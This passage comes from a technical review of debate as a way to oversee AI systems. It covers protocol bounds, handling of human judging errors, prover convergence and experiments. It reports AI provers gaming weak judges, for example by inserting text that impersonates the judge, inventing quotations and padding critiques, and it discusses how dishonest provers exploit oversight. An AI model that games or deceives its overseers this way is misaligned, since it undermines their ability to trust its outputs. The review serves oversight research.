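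A computer could easily write out all 970,299 final sub-claims. With ten rounds there would be about 9 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to write out, but sampling with ρ at 4 would take about 4.8 million runs.

The bound applies to a particular tree of sub-claims, so it doesn't rule out a better argument for the same conclusion. For example, Alice might have 60 papers in favour of the conclusion and also know of one decisive experiment.

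### Arguments in which every step matters

Sampling doesn't help with the million-step example. Because every step has to be right, Bob catches the error with probability only 1/2²⁰ per run, whether Alice halves the computation 20 times or lists all the steps at once.

The lower bound applies fully if each step requires a separate human judgement, as in a long chain of legal reasoning that fails if any step is wrong. It doesn't apply when a fixed rule settles each step, because no human judgement is needed.

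Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might get past the bound if it uses Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits of what she can compute. The test in which Bob gives Alice a number whose factors he knows is an earlier attempt at this.

Alternatively, researchers could stop treating human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could describe human judgement completely enough to use the algebra behind IP = PSPACE. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would be enough.

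### When people answer wrongly

The new protocol still requires the person to judge the last sub-claim correctly. If people get a random 1% of the final questions wrong, an honest Alice has only about a 5% chance of winning all 293 runs, so the judge would have to look at how often she loses instead. She would lose about 1% of runs if her answer is right and at least about 2.5% if it is wrong, and telling these rates apart with 99% reliability takes roughly 1,500 runs. A dishonest Bob could do more damage than random errors by steering toward questions he expects people to get wrong.

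*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate rule that assumes people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may mark up to that fraction of all questions and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. If the provers have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of changes.

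A list of marked questions could be too long to write down. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate. The judge can then show the copy any question to find out whether Bob marks it. The judge also tests the copy on randomly chosen questions to check that it doesn't mark too many.

The result depends on which questions the fraction is measured on. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer nearly every debate to the other 1%.

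In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known right answer. Dai also pointed out that all the answers relevant to one topic may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could replace every answer that Alice's argument needs.

Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the AI stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

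### Proofs with a single prover

In the protocol by Li and colleagues, an honest Bob only does a calculation and makes a random choice, so the judge could replace him with an ordinary computer program. A capable Bob can do better if he recognises a false sub-claim, but the guarantee doesn't depend on his doing so. *How to Avoid Debate* removes the second prover.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single-prover method works for every computation with a black box. The proof uses a random oracle, which gives each question a random but fixed answer. For some computations of *t* steps, the number of questions the judge asks the oracle must grow in proportion to *t*, even if the judge and the prover can exchange many messages and the prover's computing power is limited.

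*How to Avoid Debate* therefore adds a condition. One option is ε-robustness, which requires that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers doesn't change the result. An early wrong answer may affect which questions come later, so the computation continues from the wrong answer, and only answers that were changed directly count toward ε.

The most economical protocol for robust computations has three steps:

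1. Alice runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the root of a Merkle tree built from the record.
2. She gives a succinct argument, a short cryptographic proof that she has a record that matches the root and leads to the result she claims.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts those questions to the oracle.

The cryptographic proof covers the ordinary steps, and the random checks cover the oracle's answers. With ε at 1%, the judge asks 200 questions. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, the judge has at most about a 13% chance of missing all the false ones. Asking 459 questions lowers that to 1%.

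These guarantees assume that Alice can't break the hash function. *How to Avoid Debate* also gives a version that works against provers with unlimited computing power. In that version, Alice sends checksums of her answers at the start, which stop her from adjusting earlier answers to fit later checks. The judge does more work, and the number of questions grows with the number of layers of questions that depend on earlier answers.

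For a single split, Li and colleagues describe robustness as the special case of their own condition where Bob picks every sub-claim with equal probability. In the example with 66 of 99 papers in favour, he would then find a false report at least 17% of the time instead of 26%. Robustness must also hold for every input, so a majority vote doesn't qualify if some inputs lead to close votes. Bob, by contrast, checks the sensitivity of each split as Alice proposes it.

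The single-prover method also requires an exact description of the whole computation in advance. In debate, the parties need to agree only on how to combine sub-claims, and Alice can choose the sub-claims as she goes. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open how to check a task when nobody can describe how to do it.

The paper suggests making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with scattered human errors but not with a prover who concentrates false answers on one step. Suppose a result depends on every one of 100 steps, and 101 people vote on each. Alice can change a step by falsifying 51 of the 10,100 answers, or about 0.5%. With only one person per step, she would need to falsify one in 100, or 1%, so the extra votes roughly halve the fraction of answers she has to falsify.

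The other option is to require the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial. Alice then writes her questions as one polynomial, *G*, and the answers as another, *F*. She commits to both with a cryptographic scheme that lets her later reveal their values at single points. She also proves that the computation gives her result with these questions and answers.

The judge picks a random point *u*, Alice reveals *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and the judge asks the oracle whether *F*(*u*) is the right answer to *G*(*u*). One question is enough because two different polynomials of low degree agree at relatively few points. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 1,000, a false *F* can match the true answers at most at about a billion points. If the judge picks from 2¹²⁸ points, a false *F* passes the check with a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

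But a person usually couldn't work out *G*(*u*). It is like being asked about the contract clause whose first bit is 17, when a bit can only be 0 or 1. The method is better suited to databases, because a standard formula can extend their entries to such points. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the web as an example. However, the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone might have to process the entire database to answer the judge's one question.

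## Whether the provers converge

Researchers use "convergence" for three different things in debate: the provers come to agree with each other, the rules have an equilibrium in which the prover with the true claim wins, or training produces provers that play such an equilibrium. Two provers can agree on a wrong answer, and a protocol with a truthful equilibrium can still produce dishonest provers if training never reaches it.

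### Agreement between the provers

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same beliefs must assign the same probability to a claim if their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) shows that the two agents can, with high probability, bring their probabilities within ε of each other by exchanging only about 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. For a gap of 10 percentage points, that is about 100 bits, up to a constant factor.

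The number is small because each disagreement raises, on average, a quantity that has an upper limit. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their probability that a program has a bug, each combining the previous announcement with their own evidence. On average, the square of the announced probability then rises by the square of the gap between consecutive announcements. The squared probability can't exceed 1, so gaps that are typically 20 points (0.2² = 0.04) can last for at most 25 announcements.

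Agreement doesn't mean that the two have found the truth. Suppose a program fails exactly when one of two settings is on and the other is off. Each setting is on half the time, and Alice has seen one and Bob the other. Both announce a 50% chance of failure. They agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although combining what they saw would tell them whether the program fails.

Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends these results to groups of people and AI systems that must agree on many objectives and may start with different beliefs. Nayebi proves that the communication needed grows with the number of objectives and participants, however much computing power they have.

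All these theorems assume that the participants report their beliefs honestly. A zero-sum debate gives them no reason to, because Bob loses if he admits that he thinks Alice is right.

### Asking the provers to cooperate

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested the effect of instructing AI models to seek agreement. They gave hard multiple-choice questions to pairs of models ("consultants") and kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two was right. In the debate condition, each consultant had to defend its answer for five turns. In the "disagreement resolution" condition, the consultants looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer after each turn. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then chose the final answer.

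The table shows how often the judge was right, as a percentage:

| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Separate arguments from both consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge who picked by coin toss would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than that. Disagreement resolution did clearly better on average, but a judge who always sided with the stronger consultant in each pair (Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2 Thinking) would have scored 64.6%.

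The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The result therefore depended almost entirely on which consultant switched to the other's answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an especially hard test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 always agreed, but mostly on the wrong answer, and the judges were right less than 40% of the time.

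Jiang and colleagues also tried stronger judges with the first pair. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points with stronger ones, which could make better use of the opposing arguments. The models followed instructions to cooperate, without any training or reward for agreeing. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are broadly honest, so the study doesn't show what a model would do if it gained from persuading its partner to accept a false answer.

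Judges who confer can also settle on a wrong answer. In an experiment from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. When they had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, outnumbered copies gave up correct answers 25.8% of the time and wrong answers 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

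### Truth as an equilibrium

The theorems about debate concern what the best strategies are, not whether the provers agree. They differ in what they promise and in what they demand of an honest prover:

| Protocol | Honest play is | Holds for | An honest Alice must | An honest Bob must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | A dominant strategy | Every question | Have unlimited computing power | Have unlimited computing power |
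| 2023 doubly-efficient debate | A dominant strategy | Every question | Write out the whole argument | Follow the same instructions and find the first wrong step |
| Prover-estimator debate | Part of a Stackelberg equilibrium | The average over many questions | Split claims stably and know the sub-answers | Give probabilities that Alice can't fault |
| The 2026 sensitivity protocol | A dominant strategy, over enough runs | Every question | Keep each split below the sensitivity limit and know the sub-answers | Calculate weights and pick a sub-claim at random |

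Li and colleagues, who designed the sensitivity protocol, think a dominant strategy is easier to train for, but they report no experiment to support this. The reasoning is that a dominant strategy gives training a fixed target. Bob can practise against a weak, dishonest or earlier version of Alice, and what he learns is right against all of them.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Bob's best reply changes whenever Alice changes her strategy. In the earlier example of a program with one faulty function out of ten, Bob gives each function a 90% chance of being correct. If Alice then learns to recognise bugs in functions that handle dates, she can exploit these estimates, and Bob can't correct them until he learns the same skill. Alice should also choose her strategy with Bob's best reply in mind. If Bob is slow to adapt, she may learn to exploit his old mistakes instead.

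In the sensitivity protocol, choosing a sub-claim at random is close to a dominant strategy for Bob only when the judge combines the results of many runs. In a single run, Bob does better by picking the false sub-claim if he knows which one it is.

A dominant strategy can also tie with a bad one. An honest Alice wins against every Bob, but a dishonest Alice wins just as often against a Bob who never finds an error. Even though honesty is dominant, training wouldn't favor it until Bob was good enough to catch Alice's lies.

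### Play that cycles while its average settles

Training can also circle around an equilibrium without reaching it. Matching pennies is the simplest example. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they don't. In equilibrium, each shows heads half the time at random. Suppose that instead each player makes the best reply to the other's last move:

| Round | Alice | Bob | Winner |
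|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Alice |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | Bob |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | Alice |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | Bob |
| 5 | Heads | Heads | Alice |

Round 5 repeats round 1, so the cycle never ends. Averaged over four rounds, each player shows heads half the time and wins half the time, as in equilibrium, but each player's move in any single round is completely predictable.

Game theorists measure this kind of learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have won by playing the single best move in every round. In the cycle above, Alice's regret is zero, since always showing heads would also have won half the rounds. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks toward zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium, but their latest play may not.

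A developer usually deploys the latest version of a model, not an average over its training. In the earlier example of the 99 published papers, Bob should pick one of Alice's 66 favourable papers at random. During training, he might instead learn to check paper 12 every time. Alice would then learn to put her false reports elsewhere, Bob would learn to check there, and so on. Over the whole run, his choices could be spread evenly across the papers, although every version of him was easy to fool. One remedy is to save many versions and pick one at random for each debate, but this takes storage and keeps some weak early versions in use.

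### Games with too many moves to list

Standard methods for keeping regret low store a weight for every possible move. This is infeasible in debate, where a move is a piece of text, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of just 1,000 bits (about 125 characters).

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list with an optimisation oracle, a black box that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. This oracle is unrelated to the human-judgement oracle. The paper cites a proof that no efficient method can guarantee low regret with exact best replies alone.

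The solution, called "follow the perturbed leader", is to add random noise to the total reward of each move before the oracle picks the best one. Suppose Bob has shown heads 50 times and tails 49 times. Without noise, Alice now shows heads for certain, and Bob can exploit that. With enough noise, she shows heads only slightly more than half the time.

With *N* possible moves and *T* rounds, its expected total regret is at most a constant times √(*T* ln *N*). For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ moves, ln *N* is about 693. If the largest possible reward in a round is 1, and ignoring the constant, the regret per round is at most 0.26 after 10,000 rounds and 0.026 after a million. Chen and colleagues also give a new method that limits a stricter kind of regret, which compares a player's total reward with what it would have been if every use of one particular move had been replaced by a different one. This stricter regret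 matters mainly in games that aren't zero-sum.

These results assume an oracle that does the hard part of debate, finding the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts in a single step. A language model can only try to write a good argument. If it couldn't find Alice's error before, adding noise to the rewards won't help it find the error.

Chen and colleagues tried the idea on 100 reading-comprehension questions, using GPT-3.5 for both provers and the judge. Only the provers could see the text. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave a probability for each answer. The experimenters added noise to the probabilities the provers saw, made the provers' word choices more random, or did both. Doing both raised the share of correct verdicts compared with a version without noise (*p* = 0.045).

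This result is weak evidence, since it was the best of three variants and would not survive a standard correction for testing all three. The experiment also involved no training, so it couldn't show whether play converges. The judge nearly always asked for another round and became decisive only in the fifth, when its prompt stated that no rounds were left. The extra rounds therefore aren't evidence that longer arguments helped.

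### Why a rare catch is a weak signal

Even when honesty has a higher expected reward than lying, the difference may be too small to affect training. In the sensitivity protocol with ρ = 4 and three rounds, Bob is guaranteed only a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, Alice can expect 1 if she is honest and up to 63/64 if she lies, so the difference can be as small as about 0.016.

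Many training methods have a model attempt the same question several times and reinforce the attempts that scored above average. If a lying Alice makes eight attempts, there is an 88% chance that Bob catches none of them. All eight then get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. With ten rounds, the catch rate falls to 1 in 4¹⁰ (1 in 1,048,576), the same as in the million-step example, where every step has to be right.

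Small biases in the judge can easily outweigh such a signal. If a confident tone makes the judge 2 percentage points more likely to side with Alice, she gains more by learning to sound confident than by learning to be honest.

A larger penalty for each catch would correct the average penalty, but catches would still be rare. Most attempts would still look alike, and the occasional huge penalty would make training less stable. The designer could instead run hundreds of debates on each answer and reward Alice for the combined result, but this would multiply the compute needed. The remedy that needs the least compute would be for Bob to learn to recognise suspicious sub-claims, so that he catches lies more often than once in 64 runs.

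### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tested whether training can produce the Bob that prover-estimator debate needs. Both provers started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, and debated answers to reading-comprehension questions. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge and decided the final claims by majority vote.

Guan and Hou imitated the order of play in a Stackelberg game by updating Bob at every training step and Alice at every fifth. They trained Bob on the Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth (1 or 0). Alice's reward encouraged her to find claims that Bob had misjudged and to reach the right final answer.

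After up to 100 steps, neither prover had clearly improved. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and training the largest took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob answered close to 50% at every level even though he had the text.

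Guan and Hou's measurements suggest that Alice learned almost nothing, including how to deceive Bob. Her behaviour hardly moved from that of the original model, and they note that a version of Alice that never learned would probably have done as well. This conflicts with their abstract, which says that the provers converged to degenerate strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses.

The experiment shows that small models can fail to reach a truthful equilibrium that exists in theory. It isn't strong evidence against the protocol, because two conditions of the theorem failed from the start: Alice couldn't split claims sensibly, and the judges' verdicts were only weakly related to the truth. Guan and Hou argue that scale isn't the only problem, but their experiments can't separate its effect from other causes. They also kept the debates short to save computing time, so they couldn't test longer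 exchanges or obfuscated arguments.

### Training against a weaker judge

A much larger experiment from Google DeepMind gives the best evidence so far that debate training can work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a short critique. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decided whether Alice's final answer was right. It stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone.

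For comparison, they trained the same model without Bob, and Alice soon learned to fool the judge. For example, she inserted comments into her solutions that were made to look like the judge's. By 60% of the way through training, she did so almost every time. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before for much longer:

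| How Alice was trained | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and Bob | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Where nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy falls after its peak is risky.

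They also looked for cycles by letting versions of Alice play earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%, and the results then stayed fairly steady. They saw no clear cycling, but they compared only versions about 5% of the training run apart, so they could have missed a slower cycle.

Alice's answers became more accurate, but Bob's critiques did not become honest. In the main version, he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because his reward depended on Alice losing. He found real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of his critiques, they grew longer and longer, and he soon won almost every debate. The researchers think provers will learn to fool the judge unless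 the rules restrict them, and they limited critiques to 150 words.

The reward also outweighed a prompt telling Alice to give wrong answers. She followed the prompt at first, then learned to ignore it and reached about the same accuracy as before.

Debate theory assumes that the judge applies the rules correctly. Kenton and colleagues tested what happens with a judge that often doesn't. They ran two separate experiments, using the known right answers only to set Bob's reward. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong when he was rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. This matters for the hope that lies are harder to tell than to refute, because a refutation is useful only if the judge recognises it.

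Longer exchanges helped only when the judge was weak. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made no difference with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues then stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited its written answer to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, Alice's reply raised accuracy almost to the normal judge's level without a reply. The arguments got worse, with Bob inventing quotations from Alice's solution and Alice answering in capital letters.

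Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained a smaller model on easier maths problems. Alice's accuracy also rose in that study, but Bob increasingly misled the judge with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the model had little to learn because it could already solve and check most of the problems before training. Both studies used problems with definite answers, so neither shows what would happen with questions of judgement.

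### Picking the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used picking the best of more attempts as a cheaper substitute for more training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if Alice submitted the solution that scored best out of ten, or if Bob chose the best of ten critiques.

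The experiments used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone won Alice more debates but made her less accurate. Adding a critique from Bob removed this effect. Having Bob pick his best critique brought no measurable further gain on any of the three kinds of problem.

This seems to conflict with early tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. They concluded that Bob must learn alongside Alice. The studies may be measuring different things. Picking the best of ten can select only solutions that the model would already write fairly often, while long training can discover tricks that were extremely rare at first, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed Bob might cope with best-of-ten selection but not with long training. Arcadia Alignment also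 warns that its method can't detect small benefits from a better Bob, because the estimates become noisier as the selection becomes stricter.

In theory, Bob should make the best reply to Alice, but Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that a decent reply may be enough when Alice is under little pressure to deceive. Lengthening the exchange with a reply from Alice raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. To check whether debate helped only because it used more text, the researchers let Alice write at greater length before answering. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra writing helped more on formal proofs.

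### Which judges benefit

Convergence in training is useful only if the judge's verdicts reward the truth. Until 2024, most successes of debate with language models came from tests where the judge couldn't see the text the questions were about, so the provers could help simply by quoting it. In newer studies, the judge has the same information as the provers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used pairs of models in which the stronger one wrote and criticised solutions and the weaker one judged them. The critic could agree with a solution it thought was right. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same team's update from June, added maths problems.

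Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. If 60.8% of the answers are right, a judge that approves all of them is correct 60.8% of the time but scores only 0.378.

| Task | Prover / judge | Solution only | With the author's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
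| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
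| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate clearly beat the author's defence alone in five of the eight rows. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability, which varies with the task. Judges below that level summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

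Part of debate's gain comes from what it is compared with. On maths, every judge did worse after hearing only the author's defence than after seeing just the solution. Compared with seeing only the solution, debate helped in four rows, made almost no difference in three and did harm in one.

Longer exchanges didn't help. A single critique did about as well as a full debate in most rows, and the weakest maths judge did better with the critique alone.

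Even the judges that benefited relied heavily on the critic. In one set of results for Qwen3.5-35B, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of the difference may be because the problems the critic got wrong were harder. But the theory depends on a judge who can check the last disputed point independently, and these judges often seem to have accepted the critic's claims without checking them.

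A commenter on the update objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, and that the method is more like giving a grader an assistant. The team accepted that the setup wasn't adversarial. Nobody trained the models on the verdicts, so the results show which judges could supply a useful reward but not what provers would learn from it.

People may make better use of debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, participants read short debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The experimenters chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The share who correctly chose between two statements rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Hearing from a single AI adviser had no such effect.

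Combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate after reading it did not improve accuracy. A judge who is right 65% of the time can provide a useful reward over many questions, but only if the judge's errors follow no consistent pattern. If the provers can learn which false arguments people tend to believe, training will reward those arguments.
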